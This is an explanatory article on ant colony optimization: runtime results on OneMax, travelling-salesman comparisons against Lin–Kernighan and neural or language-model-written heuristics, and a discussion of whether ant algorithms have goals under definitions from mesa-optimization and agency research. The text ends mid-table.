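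Three years earlier, *Runtime Analysis of a Simple Ant Colony Optimization Algorithm* (Neumann and Witt, 2007) had presented the first running-time analysis of an ant algorithm. Its algorithm, 1-ANT, also uses one ant and a record, but it changes the pheromone only when the new string is at least as good as the record.

This difference makes the algorithm perform very badly when evaporation is slow. Suppose all values are still at 1/2 when an ant builds a string with 60 ones, and the update moves each value 2 percent of the way toward that string. The average of future strings rises from 50 ones to 50.2, but the next update happens only if an ant builds a string with at least 60, and only about 3 percent of strings qualify. Each success raises the record by more than it raises the average, so successes become rarer. A program that reinforced the same string with 60 ones in every round would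 have raised the average to 56.4 after 50 rounds.

Neumann and Witt proved that the running time of 1-ANT on the test function depends sharply on the evaporation rate ρ. The running time is almost certainly exponential in a power of n when ρ is smaller than 1/n by a factor that grows as a power of n, and almost certainly at most of order n² when ρ is larger than 1/n by such a factor. When ρ is above roughly 1/3, 1-ANT behaves exactly like the (1+1) algorithm on every problem.

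1-ANT rescales its pheromone after each update, so its ρ has a different meaning than in the other algorithms, and the threshold of 1/n does not correspond to very slow evaporation. An update moves a bit's probability by the fraction 2nρ/(1 − ρ + 2nρ) of the distance to the rewarded value, which is about two thirds at ρ = 1/n. Exponential running times therefore arise when the updates become small relative to the length of the string, and the threshold of 1/n does not apply to the other algorithms.

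*A running time analysis of an Ant Colony Optimization algorithm* contrasts this result with an algorithm that uses many ants and solves OneMax in on the order of (n² log n)/ρ rounds. The algorithm of Kötzing and colleagues has only one ant, as 1-ANT does, but needs polynomial time because it reinforces the record in every round. Having only one ant therefore does not by itself explain why 1-ANT fails.

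### Two ants and no record

An algorithm can also work without storing the best solution found so far. In *Update Strength in EDAs and ACO*, Sudholt and Witt (2016) studied an algorithm in which two ants each build a string and the better string receives the pheromone, with the same update formula and limits as before. This is iteration-best updating with the smallest possible colony.

The difficulty is that the program compares whole strings but updates the pheromone for every bit. Suppose one string has at least two more ones than the other in 99 of the 100 positions. That string wins whatever its value at the remaining bit, and the program reinforces that value. The bit's pheromone rises by ρ(1 − p) with probability p and falls by ρp with probability 1 − p, so the average change is zero. Sudholt and Witt call this a random-walk step.

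A given bit can affect which of the two strings wins only if their scores on the other bits are nearly equal. In these rounds, called biased steps, the program reinforces a 0 only if both strings have a 0 in that position, so the bit's pheromone rises on average by ρp(1 − p). At the start of a run with 100 bits, only about 11 percent of rounds are biased steps for a given bit.

Early in the run, a bit's value therefore drifts upward by about 0.028ρ per round, while random changes move it up or down by ρ/2. If these rates stayed constant, the two effects would compare as follows:

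| Evaporation rate | Rounds | Upward drift | Typical random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

With fast evaporation, chance can push many bits to the lower limit before the ants have made enough informative comparisons. Biologists call similar random changes in gene frequencies genetic drift. Real ant colonies show the same effect when they settle on one of two equally long branches.

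A wrong bit at the lower limit is hard to correct, because an ant sets it to 1 only once in n attempts on average. Sudholt and Witt proved that the running time is at least of order √n/ρ + n log n. Faster evaporation reduces the first term but not the second, because when ρ is well above 1/(√n log n), some bits will usually have ended up at the lower limit. The best choice of ρ is therefore close to that value, where the algorithm needs on the order of n log n evaluations, like the (1+1) algorithm. For n = 100, this ρ is about 0.02, ignoring constant factors.

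If ρ is larger than some multiple of 1/log n, the expected time is exponential. For intermediate values of ρ, the expected time is less clear. *Runtime Analysis of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on the LeadingOnes Benchmark* (2025) reports that a closely related algorithm, the compact genetic algorithm, is strictly slower than n log n for part of this range. It also compares two strings but changes each probability by a fixed amount. *Runtime Analysis of a Compact Genetic Algorithm on a Truly Multi-valued OneMax* (2026) applies the split into random-walk and biased steps to strings whose positions can take more than two values.

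### How many ants are enough

A program that keeps neither pheromone nor a record of its best string needs more than two new strings per round. Suppose it copies the current string of 100 bits several times, flips each bit with probability 1/100, and always continues from the best copy, even if that copy is worse than the original. Each copy has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one flipped bit, and near the optimum almost every flip makes the string worse. The chance that every copy contains a flipped bit is 40 percent with two copies but only 1 percent with ten. For strings of n bits, such algorithms need on the order of log n copies per round to solve OneMax efficiently.

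Neumann, Sudholt and Witt (2010), in *A few ants are enough*, proved that two ants suffice for any n if evaporation is slow enough. They attribute this to the pheromone, which stores the results of many earlier ants. They also proved that the running time is exponential when there are too few ants for the evaporation rate, so a designer can counter harmful random drift by adding ants or slowing evaporation. This resembles the choice in gradient ascent between averaging many ants' estimates and taking many small steps.

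*A Finite Markov Chain Analysis of the Simplified Swarm Optimisation Update Rule* (2026) studies a different kind of swarm, whose members copy parts of the best solution found so far. The paper's upper bounds on the time to optimize OneMax do not improve as the swarm grows, because only the member that holds the best solution is sure to search near it. Larger swarms could still be faster in practice, since these are only upper bounds.

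Extra ants can help more when they start in different places. Manthey and colleagues describe a map on which a version of MAX-MIN Ant System needs exponential time to find shortest paths if every ant starts from the same point. Starting one ant from each point, as described earlier, reduces this to polynomial time if the evaporation rate is constant. Besides enlarging the sample, each additional ant evaluates a path from its own starting point, so the program can evaluate a decision near the destination before any ant has made all the earlier decisions correctly.

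### When comparisons are unreliable

OneMax always returns the correct number of ones in a string. *Analysis of Search Heuristics in the Multi-Armed Bandit Setting* (Brandt, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem without this certainty. It has n separate options instead of strings, and the best option wins each comparison with another option with probability 1 − p.

Their version of the (1+1) algorithm keeps one option, compares it with a random challenger, and continues with the winner. If every other option beats the best one with the same probability p, the algorithm holds the best option in the long run with probability

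(1 − p) / (1 − p + (n − 1)p)

With 100 options and p = 0.01, the best option is the incumbent only 50 percent of the time. It loses about once in 100 rounds, and after a loss it takes about 100 rounds to be drawn as the challenger again. With p = 0.1, it is the incumbent only 8 percent of the time.

The ant version keeps a pheromone value for each option, draws two options in proportion to these values, and reinforces the winner. Brandt and colleagues proved that the best option's probability quickly approaches a level below 1, with a gap proportional to p regardless of the number of options. A single unlucky comparison removes only part of the best option's pheromone. The (1+1) algorithm can reach a similar reliability by repeating each comparison many times. So pheromone, as a memory of past results, gives the ant version a clear advantage on this problem, although the two methods need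 a similar number of evaluations on OneMax.

### What sets the pressure

The three ant algorithms for OneMax respond in opposite ways to the evaporation rate, using each algorithm's own definition of ρ:

| Algorithm | What earns pheromone | Fast evaporation | Slow evaporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ant with a record | The best-so-far string, in every round | Same as the (1+1) algorithm at ρ = 1 | Time grows at most in proportion to 1/ρ |
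| 1-ANT | A new string, if it is at least as good as the record | Same as the (1+1) algorithm above about 1/3 | Exponential time |
| Two ants without a record | The better of two new strings, in every round | Exponential time | Time grows in proportion to √n/ρ |

The selection rule, which decides which solutions receive pheromone and when, therefore matters most. It determines whether an update can be too strong, too weak, or merely slow. Once the rule is fixed, the update strength can change the number of evaluations needed from about a thousand to more than any computer could carry out. On this problem, the number of ants matters mainly when the algorithm keeps no record of the best solution so far, and even then slow evaporation can substitute for more ants.

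With the right settings, the colonies need as many evaluations as the (1+1) algorithm, up to a constant factor. The proofs are therefore no evidence that a colony applies more pressure on OneMax than a single optimizer, beyond savings such as the 30 percent in the experiments. Sudholt and Witt expect their lower bounds to hold for every function with a single optimum, but have proved them only for OneMax.

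None of these settings contains the objective. All three algorithms use the number of ones only to compare strings, so replacing it with its square would change nothing. Reversing the comparison would send each colony toward the string of all zeros, which it would reach in exactly the same average time.

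## Optimization pressure on the travelling salesman problem

On OneMax, colonies with the right settings need about as many evaluations as a single optimizer. Evaluation counts are less informative on the travelling salesman problem, because local search can evaluate an exchange using only a few distances, while an ant has to build a whole tour.

### The 1996 comparison

Dorigo and colleagues compared Ant System with tabu search and simulated annealing on Oliver30, a 30-city problem. They ran each method ten times, for one hour per run, on the same type of computer. Tabu search and simulated annealing each work by repeatedly changing a single tour. Tabu search moves to the best tour it can reach with a small change, even if that tour is longer than the current one, and keeps a list of recent changes that it is not allowed to undo. Simulated annealing tries random changes and accepts one that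 adds d to the length with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the run. It accepts a change that adds 4 to the length 14 percent of the time when T is 2, but only about 3 times in 10,000 when T is 0.5.

Ant System averaged a tour length of 420.4, tabu search 420.6 and simulated annealing 459.8. Distances were rounded to whole numbers, which makes the length of the best-known tour 420 instead of 423.741. The annealing program was probably badly tuned. Farthest insertion, which builds a single tour by repeatedly adding the city farthest from those already in it, gave 428 without any search. Dorigo and Gambardella later compared Ant Colony System with published results for another annealing program on five maps of 50 cities. The annealing program's tours were at most 2.4 percent longer than Ant Colony System's, and slightly shorter on one map.

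Specialised local search matched the ants in far less time. From six kinds of starting tour, including random ones, Lin–Kernighan local search always reached a tour length of 420 or 421. The simpler 2-exchange reached lengths between 421 and 663, depending on the starting tour.

Counting tours instead of time favors the ant algorithm. On a 75-city map, Ant Colony System found a tour of the optimal length, 535, after building 3,480 tours, while a published simulated annealing program needed 173,250 tours to reach a length of 580. Each annealing evaluation can take much less computation, however, so Ant Colony System applied more optimization pressure per evaluation here but not necessarily more per second.

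### How Lin–Kernighan and LKH work

Lin–Kernighan search improves one tour by exchanging a variable number of edges. It removes an edge, adds a shorter one from one of the loose ends, removes an edge next to the new one, and so on. At each stage it checks whether closing the gap would give a shorter tour.

Suppose the search removes an edge of length 10, adds one of length 4, and removes another of length 9. Closing the tour then requires an edge of length 12, which would make the tour 19 − 16 = 3 shorter. A method limited to exchanging two edges would stop there, but this search can continue without adding that closing edge. If it adds an edge of length 5 and removes one of length 7, and the new closing edge has length 8, the removed edges total 26 and the added ones 17, so the tour becomes 9 shorter.

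To avoid unpromising sequences, the search requires the total length removed to exceed the total length added at every stage before it closes the tour. This positive gain criterion rules out few improvements in principle, because an improving sequence can always start at an edge from which the running gain stays positive.

Keld Helsgaun's program LKH, published in 2000, can exchange five edges in a single step. It usually considers only about five edges per city, which it ranks by estimating how much longer the shortest network connecting all the cities would be if that network had to contain a given edge. This is a better guide than the edge's length, since a short edge can still be a poor choice for the tour as a whole.

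*Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020) calls LKH the uncontested state of the art among heuristic solvers. It also describes LKH-2, which divides very large maps into smaller ones, merges several good tours into a better one, and uses the edges that good tours tend to share to guide its changes. Pheromone stores similar information about edges. LKH-2 is therefore a single optimizer in that it selects centrally what to keep, but it uses information from more than one tour.

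### Why exchanging edges is faster than building tours

An ant that chooses the right edge 99 percent of the time still includes about ten wrong edges, on average, in a tour of 1,000 cities, and it builds a tour with none only about once in 23,000 attempts. An edge exchange, by contrast, replaces a few edges of an existing tour and keeps the rest.

Local search also evaluates each change separately. Suppose an ant's tour differs from the best-so-far tour in ten places, where three changes shorten it by 1 km each and seven lengthen it by 1 km each. The tour is 4 km longer overall, so a program that rewards only the best tour discards all ten changes, including the three improvements. Local search could test the changes one at a time and keep those three, provided that the changes don't depend on each other. The two-ant algorithm for OneMax has the same weakness as the ants here because it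 also compares whole solutions.

Dorigo and Gambardella report that when local search gets stuck, making a small random change to the last or best tour works better than starting again from a new one. A common choice is the double bridge, which cuts the tour into four pieces A, B, C and D and joins them in the order A, C, B, D. It replaces only four edges, but Lin–Kernighan search cannot undo it in one step. *Homotopic Convex Transformation* (2019) tests, among other methods, one that alternates double bridges with Lin–Kernighan search on maps with up to 20,000 random cities.

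### Local search inside the colony

Dorigo and Gambardella added local search to Ant Colony System by improving every finished tour before updating the pheromone. They used a restricted 3-exchange, which replaces three edges without reversing any part of the tour. The table shows the average excess over the shortest tour and the average time to find the best tour of a run. The last column gives published results for a genetic algorithm that combines pairs of tours and uses its own local search.

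| Cities | Ants alone | Ants with local search | Genetic algorithm with local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1.7% | 0.01% in 238 s | 0.00% in 253 s |
| 318 | Not reported | 0.00% in 537 s | 0.00% in 2,054 s |
| 532 | 3.0% | 0.11% in 810 s | 0.03% in 11,780 s |
| 783 | 3.0% | 0.36% in 1,280 s | 0.01% in 21,210 s |

Local search removed most of the excess tour length and also saved time. On 783 cities, the ants alone built 991,276 tours to reach their best result, which took 36 hours at about 0.13 seconds per tour. With local search, they needed 21 minutes. The computer used for the local search runs had four times the clock speed, which explains only part of the difference.

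Dorigo and Gambardella concede that the genetic algorithm did better on these maps. However, it ran for about 15 and 17 times as long on the two largest, so the results do not show which method was better given equal running time.

They also tested five maps where distances depend on the direction of travel. On all five, the ant algorithm matched or beat a related genetic algorithm, in less time and on a slower computer. Both methods used a very similar 3-exchange local search, so the result is better evidence that the colony supplied good tours for local search to improve.

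Local search also applies the objective at a second point in the algorithm. It compares edge lengths before accepting each change, so length now affects a tour while the program is still working on it. If a designer reversed the deposit rule to reward the longest tours, local search would still shorten the tours it received, although it would start from worse ones.

### The pheromone's share

Dorigo and Gambardella measured the effect of pheromone without local search by comparing a normal colony with ants that neither sensed nor deposited pheromone, giving both the same computing time. On a small problem with four ants, the normal colony always found the shortest tour within 300 milliseconds, while the ants without pheromone had not found it after 800. The ants without pheromone were ahead for the first 150 milliseconds, because updating pheromone takes time and its values were not yet useful.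 On Oliver30, removing pheromone worsened the results more than removing the heuristic information did.

The evidence is less direct when the algorithm includes local search. On the 318-city map, Dorigo and Gambardella found that their ants performed about as well as the large-step Markov chain, which keeps a single tour, changes it with random double bridges, repairs the result with nearly the same 3-exchange, and uses simulated annealing to decide whether to keep it. If random changes work as well as pheromone with the same repair, pheromone contributes little on that map. A stronger test would use many maps and compare the full algorithm with a version that has the same local search and running time but constant pheromone.

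Strong local search can also undo the ants' choices. *Beyond Static Priors* reports an attempt to train a neural network to guide ants on 200-city maps, using tour lengths after local search as feedback. With a full 2-exchange search, the network failed to learn because the search changed so much of each tour that its length no longer reflected the network's choices. Stopping the search early preserved more of the signal but left the tours longer.

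### Ants that change one tour

Recent ant algorithms for large maps avoid building whole tours. In *Applying ACO To Large Scale TSP Instances* (2017), each ant changes only part of its own best tour. Results improved when the program occasionally applied 2-exchange, and again when it also limited how much of the tour an ant could change.

Rafał Skinderowicz's Focused ACO makes even smaller changes. *NeuFACO* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each ant copies a good tour and follows it, using pheromone and heuristic information to choose the next city. If the chosen city is not already next on the tour, the ant moves it there. For example, if an ant at B on the tour A–B–C–D–E–F–A chooses E, the tour becomes A–B–E–C–D–F–A. The program can calculate the change in length from six distances. Once the ant has introduced eight new edges, it follows the rest of the old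 tour unchanged. Local search then examines only the parts near the new edges.

On a 1,000-city map, more than 99 percent of the tour stays the same before local search. The process closely resembles a single optimizer repeatedly applying double-bridge moves. The pheromone's main remaining role is to guide which edges to try next.

### Neural networks as heuristic information

*DeepACO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced hand-written heuristic information with the output of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. On eight problems, it consistently outperformed ant algorithms without the network. Later systems have combined this idea with Focused ACO.

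Tran and colleagues compared three algorithms guided by neural networks on the same hardware, each with 100 ants and 100 rounds. On 1,000-city maps, DeepACO's tours were 4.32 percent longer than the shortest after 659 seconds, GFACS's were 2.48 percent longer after 731 seconds, and NeuFACO's were 2.00 percent longer after 2.0 seconds. Since all three had neural guidance, most of the roughly 300-fold difference in speed must come from how the ants search and from the implementation. Tran and colleagues credit the restricted changes and local search.

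Their broader comparison is less reliable because it combines their own results with figures from other papers. It lists *DeepACO* at 2.87 percent in 1.1 minutes on 1,000 cities, much better than in their own test. At 500 cities, it gives *NeuFACO* an average length of 16.43, below the exact solver's 16.55. An exact solver finds the shortest tour, so the two averages cannot both be correct for the same set of maps.

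*Beyond Static Priors* is a cleaner test of neural guidance. Its network periodically takes the current pheromone values and best tour as input, then adjusts the ants' preferences. It learned to discourage edges that had received too much pheromone and to direct the ants to less explored parts of the map. The table compares the same Focused ACO-style solver with and without the network after 10,000 rounds. The percentages show how much longer the tours are than those found by LKH-3, a later version of LKH.

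| Cities | Ants without network | Ants with network | Time used by LKH-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48% in 5.4 s | 0.20% in 3.7 s | 1.7 min |
| 5,000 | 1.65% in 15.6 s | 0.75% in 10.4 s | 12 min |
| 10,000 | 2.02% in 26.8 s | 0.82% in 17.9 s | 33 min |
| 50,000 | 2.78% in 1.9 min | 1.25% in 1.3 min | 10 h |
| 100,000 | 3.12% in 3.7 min | 1.90% in 2.9 min | 25 h |

The network improved the tours at every size. It also saved time, not counting training, because its better-placed changes needed less repair. The advantage appears slowly on very large maps. After only 1,000 rounds with 100,000 cities, the excess was 6.73 percent with the network and 6.76 percent without it.

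### Ants against LKH and exact solvers

LKH-3 found shorter tours at every size in the table, but it ran for about 110 times as long as the guided ants on 10,000 cities and about 520 times as long on 100,000. The ants can deliver a good tour long before LKH-3 finishes, but the table doesn't show which method is better given equal running time.

A rough extrapolation suggests that the ants would not catch up with LKH-3 even if they ran for as long. On 10,000 cities, doubling the rounds from 5,000 to 10,000 reduced the guided ants' excess from 0.97 to 0.82 percent, or by about 15 percent. If each further doubling reduced the excess by the same proportion, they would still be about 0.26 percent behind after 33 minutes.

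LKH can also be much faster than the table suggests. *Reinforced Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun Algorithms for the Traveling Salesman Problems* (2022) reports that on a standard map with 1,173 cities, LKH's tours averaged 0.005 percent above the best-known tour after 2.4 seconds. The guided ants needed 3.7 seconds to get within 0.20 percent on maps with 1,000 cities. The maps and computers differ, but LKH probably applies more optimization pressure per second at this size.

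LKH's speed varies greatly, however. On a map with 1,577 cities, it took 545 seconds and ended with a tour 0.06 percent longer than the best known. The best tour that Ant Colony System found on that map in the 1990s, without local search, was more than 3 percent longer than the best known. Lin–Kernighan methods tend to be slower on maps where cities are clustered. Removing a long edge between two clusters creates such a large apparent gain that the positive gain criterion then rules out very little.

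On very large maps, even LKH is slow. *A Speed-up for Helsgaun's TSP Heuristic by Relaxing the Positive Gain Criterion* (2024) reports that LKH averaged about 56 hours per run on one map with 100,000 cities. The paper's modified version of LKH took 21 percent less time and found a slightly shorter best tour. Ant colony algorithms are most useful at this scale when the user needs a tour within minutes and can accept one 2 or 3 percent longer than the best.

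For about 1,000 cities, a user may not need a heuristic. The exact solver Concorde finds a shortest tour and proves no shorter one exists. Tran and colleagues list times of 10.7 seconds for 500 cities and 108 seconds for 1,000. In their own test, *DeepACO* took longer than that, and its tours were still 4.32 percent longer than the shortest. However, the Concorde times come from other papers and probably from different computers.

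### Code written by language models

Language models can now write parts of an ant algorithm. *MuEvo* (Lv, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to rewrite nine components together, including the choice of candidate cities and the handling of stagnation. It also applies this method to a hyper-heuristic, a controller that decides which of several small improvement procedures to apply next. Each run lasted at most 300 seconds. The table shows the average excess length over the best-known tours for four groups of standard maps.

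| Method | Smallest maps | Small maps | Medium maps | Large maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ant algorithm | 4.8% | 66.0% | 173.6% | 199.8% |
| *DeepACO* | 14.6% | 43.7% | 105.1% | 205.2% |
| Ants with rewritten components | 0.8% | 3.2% | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Human-designed hyper-heuristic | 1.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Hyper-heuristic with rewritten components | 0.7% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

The rewritten ant algorithm greatly outperforms the plain one, but the plain one is a very weak baseline. On Oliver30, always going to the nearest city gives a tour only 40 percent longer than the best, so an ant algorithm that ends 200 percent above the best-known tour after five minutes is barely optimizing at that size. On the two groups of larger maps, the rewritten algorithm did worse than the human-designed hyper-heuristic.

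Other studies use similar baselines. In *RoCo*, Xu, Wei and Chen (2025) have four language-model agents write and criticise heuristics for ant algorithms. Their baselines are a plain ant algorithm, *DeepACO* and other machine-written heuristics. Such tests can show that one way of generating heuristics is better than another, but not how the resulting ant algorithms compare with LKH.

*Ant Colony Optimisation applied to the Travelling Santa Problem* compares ants that minimize energy with ants that minimize distance, and judges both by energy. On 15 and 30 cities, the energy-minimizing ants used up to 10 percent less energy. This shows that changing the objective worked, but it is weak evidence of how well ants solve the problem compared with another method.

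### Where ants are competitive

*A Metaheuristic Optimization Framework for Discrete Optimization under Strict Time Limits* (Çalıkyılmaz, Nayak and Groppe, 2026) is one of the few recent studies that give ant algorithms and single optimizers equal time. It tests many configurations of ant algorithms, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing with 50 to 500 milliseconds of processor time, and compares the best configuration of each kind at each time limit.

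Ant algorithms did best on most travelling salesman problems with 50 or 100 cities and randomly drawn distances. Their lead was largest when the distances varied most. Results were mixed on four standard maps based on real coordinates, and on each map they failed to lead at one or more time limits.

The test favoured the ants even though all the algorithms had equal processor time. The ants could use distances between cities as heuristic information, while annealing and the genetic algorithm could use only the length of complete tours. Annealing also had no way to calculate how an exchange changed the tour's length from just a few distances, which is the main advantage of modifying a single tour. The test shows that ants can be a good general-purpose choice for very short runs, but it does not compare them with a well-designed local search for this problem.

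Scheduling has long been a standard application of ant algorithms, but they did poorly in these tests. In dividing jobs among identical machines, they did worse than both competing algorithms at every time limit. On randomly generated problems where some jobs could not run at the same time, annealing did best and the ant algorithms did much worse. They also did poorly on most problems of dividing the points of a network into two groups. The tests used general-purpose ant algorithms and very short runs, so an ant algorithm designed for a particular scheduling problem might do better.

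Ant colony optimization looks more promising on delivery problems with limited vehicle capacity. In tests by Lv and colleagues, ants with rewritten components beat the rewritten hyper-heuristic on two of four groups of such problems. In one group, the excess was 1.1 percent for the ants and 4.2 percent for the hyper-heuristic. Capacity limits make it harder to exchange customers between routes, but an ant can check the limit each time it adds a customer.

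In 1996, Dorigo and colleagues argued that ants would be most useful on variants of well-known problems where the best specialised method cannot be used. Their example was the travelling salesman problem with different distances in each direction. Reversing part of such a tour changes the length of every edge in that part, so an ordinary 2-exchange becomes much slower. An ant only needs separate distances and pheromone values for the two directions.

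Ant algorithms may also suit problems that change over time, because pheromone preserves information about alternatives to the current best solution. AntNet's low packet delays under changing traffic are consistent with this, but it was not compared with a specialised local search. Old pheromone can also prevent a colony from adapting, as in the model where worms stayed at a food patch after it had lost its value. A single optimizer can also adapt by repairing its previous tour after each change.

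## Whether an ant colony algorithm has a goal

Whether an ant algorithm has the goal of finding short tours depends on what a goal is, and finding them quickly does not settle the question. The main definitions disagree. Some require an objective inside the system, while others depend on what the system does when something changes. Even under one definition, the answer can differ for a single ant, a whole algorithm and a real colony.

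### Two changes to a bridge

Two changes to a simple case make the definitions easier to compare. In the simple case, Ant System's ants cross the bridge with branches of lengths 3 and 5 and use no heuristic information. At an evaporation rate of 0.1, the short branch carries 90 percent of the traffic after about 61 ants.

The first change swaps the lengths of the branches at that moment. The next ant still takes the old branch with probability 0.9, because the pheromone has not changed, but it now deposits less there. In the averaged equations, traffic is evenly split after another 41 ants, and 90 percent is on the new short branch after 88.

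The second change keeps the branches the same and reverses the reward, so that longer branches receive more pheromone. Depositing L/15 instead of 1/L gives 0.2 for the short branch and 0.33 for the long one. The two branches receive the same amounts after a swap, so the pheromone moves to the long branch at the same speed.

| Component | After swapping the branches | After reversing the reward |
|---|---|---|
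| Ants' choice formula | No change | No change |
| Heuristic information, if the ants use it | Favours the new short branch at once | Still favours the short branch |
| Pheromone | Moves to the new short branch | Moves to the long branch |
| Best-so-far record | Keeps the old branch, with an outdated length | Keeps the short branch, unless the designer also reverses the comparison |

The record can prevent a colony from adapting at all. After the swap, it still lists the old branch with a length of 3. The new short branch also has length 3, so it only ties the record. If a path must be strictly shorter to replace the record, and only the recorded path receives pheromone, every deposit continues to go to a branch that now has length 5.

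A real colony has no reward formula to reverse, but a faster surface on the long branch could have a similar effect. If that branch is twice as long and the ants walk three times as fast on it, crossing it takes two thirds as long as crossing the short one. The fire ants' bent trails suggest that a new trail would form on the long branch. The closest evidence on the swap comes from the bridge experiments in which the short branch opened late and the colonies stayed on the long one.

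### Searching with an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, although the person who designed it did.

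Ant System as a whole meets this definition, because it builds thousands of tours and scores each with a length formula in its code. A single ant in Ant System does not, because it builds one tour without comparing it to others. An ant in Ant Colony System is a borderline case. Nine times out of ten, it compares the available edges and takes the one with the highest product of pheromone and heuristic information. This is a small search with an explicit score, but the score is not tour length. A real colony does not meet the definition, because nothing in it represents the length of a path.

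The definition also covers programs that barely guide their search. Blind random sampling qualifies if it keeps a record of the shortest tour. Ant System also qualifies on the four-edge tree, even though its average solution gets worse there. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Ant System's behavior on the tree gives some reason to doubt that search is sufficient.

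Critics can also say that the definition leaves out too much. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, points out that it excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments without any apparent search. Demski divides optimization into two clusters:

- In selection, a process can try any option and gets feedback on each, and only the final choice matters. Simulated annealing is an example.
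- In control, a process follows a single path, and every step matters because it affects what is possible later. A heat-seeking missile is an example.

A single ant in Ant System is a controller, because it cannot revisit a city and a poor early choice can force it to take a long edge at the end. Ant System as a whole is a selection process, because the user needs only the final tour. If the distances change, the poor tours it builds while adapting waste only computing time. A real colony is a controller, because its ants spend time and energy on every trip, including the slow trips they make while the colony adapts. AntNet is also a controller, because packets sent over a slow link arrive late.

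The line between selection and control is blurred, because any efficient search has to decide what to evaluate next, which is itself a control problem. Demski gives the example of estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which model where good solutions are likely to be, much as pheromone does. Demski does not formally define the terms and suggests that they may describe two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. The distinction is still useful for ant algorithms, because one can judge the final tour separately from how well the pheromone guided the evaluations.

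### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Another definition doesn't require search. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) cites Alex Flint, who calls something an optimizing system if it reliably ends up in one of a few target states from a much larger set of starting states, despite disturbances. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. A bottle cap does not, because water that has escaped stays outside the bottle.

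Ant System qualifies as having a goal on the bridge, because the averaged process returns to the short branch even if someone overwrites the pheromone so that the long branch has 90 percent of it. A single run returns less reliably, but a minimum pheromone value, as in MAX-MIN Ant System, makes recovery possible from more starting states.

A program that adds pheromone only to the best solution found so far can recover from wrong pheromone values but not from a wrong record of that solution's length. If someone changes the recorded length to 1, no real path will be short enough to replace it.

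If someone moves an ant to another unvisited city halfway through building its tour, the ant still completes a tour, but not necessarily a short one. Its target is therefore any complete tour. A real colony on a bridge with two equal branches reliably ends up with most of its ants on one of them. By this definition, gathering on one branch is a target even though neither branch is better.

Ant System is just as much an optimizing system when the reward is reversed, but its target becomes the long branch. On the four-edge tree, however, the low point in average quality is not a target in this sense, because any small difference between the two sides leads the colony away from it.

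Kenton and colleagues object that this definition does not show which part of a system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggests asking whether the system can be redirected toward another target, but Kenton and colleagues answer that changing almost any part of a system changes the outcome. In the bridge example, changing either the deposit formula or the length of a branch redirects the colony.

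One reply is that some systems have no separate part that does the optimizing. A tree grows back after losing a branch, yet no single part directs the growth. *Stigmergic optimal transport* likewise describes the environment as a distributed memory that links agents' actions across space and time. If this is right, the trail is part of the system that has the target, and it is a mistake to look for the target in the ants alone.

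### Predicting ants as agents or as devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways to predict a system's behavior. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. This stance is justified when it helps with prediction.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this choice into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that connects inputs to actions, and an agent by a goal and a policy that usually takes the best action for that goal. Averaging over many possible rules gives the probability D of the observed behavior if the system is a device. Averaging over possible goals gives the probability G if it is an agent. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

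G / (G + D)

The test used a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as likely as the device description did. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the agent description still fit better. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description fit better by a factor of more than 100 million.

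For a single ant, the device description is usually better. In the example of four towns on a straight road, an ant that starts at C, with equal pheromone everywhere and β = 5, has an 81 percent chance of building the 15 km tour, the longest of the three. Someone who assumed that the ant wanted a short tour would expect 13 km. Assuming instead that it wants to visit the nearest town next predicts its behavior about as well as the choice formula does. The ant resembles a thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues place on the borderline because both descriptions are about equally simple.

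Whether the whole algorithm counts as having a goal depends on who is predicting its output. Nobody can follow the 435 pheromone values of a 30-city map by hand, so a person predicts better by assuming that the program will return a short tour. An observer with the code, the random seed and a computer can predict the exact tour without referring to a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition depends on the observer and call it relative.

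The description "the colony seeks the shortest path" predicts how real Argentine ants behaved in most of the original bridge experiments, but not in those where the short branch opened late. The choice formula and the walking times explain both sets of results. The device description is therefore better once the evidence includes experiments in which the bridge changed.

Kenton and colleagues criticize this method for considering only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any agent could, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. They add that when a system has very few possible behaviors, describing it in terms of a goal cannot make the description much shorter. The choice between two branches is such a case. Observing the system for longer and under varied conditions reduces both problems, but the observer has to know which conditions to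 vary.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's idea but replace the yes-or-no question with a score. It measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. (A utility function gives each outcome a value.) For a single choice, the model assigns option a a probability proportional to

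exp(b · U(a))

where U(a) is the option's expected utility. The number b describes how closely the system pursues the goal, with 0 meaning random choice, and the method uses the value of b that fits best. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the system's choices, minus the logarithm of one divided by the number of options.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. A mouse that walks toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

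The same calculation works for ants if the short branch is on the left in half the tests and on the right in the other half.

| What faces both arrangements | Ants on the short branch | Score |
|---|---|---|
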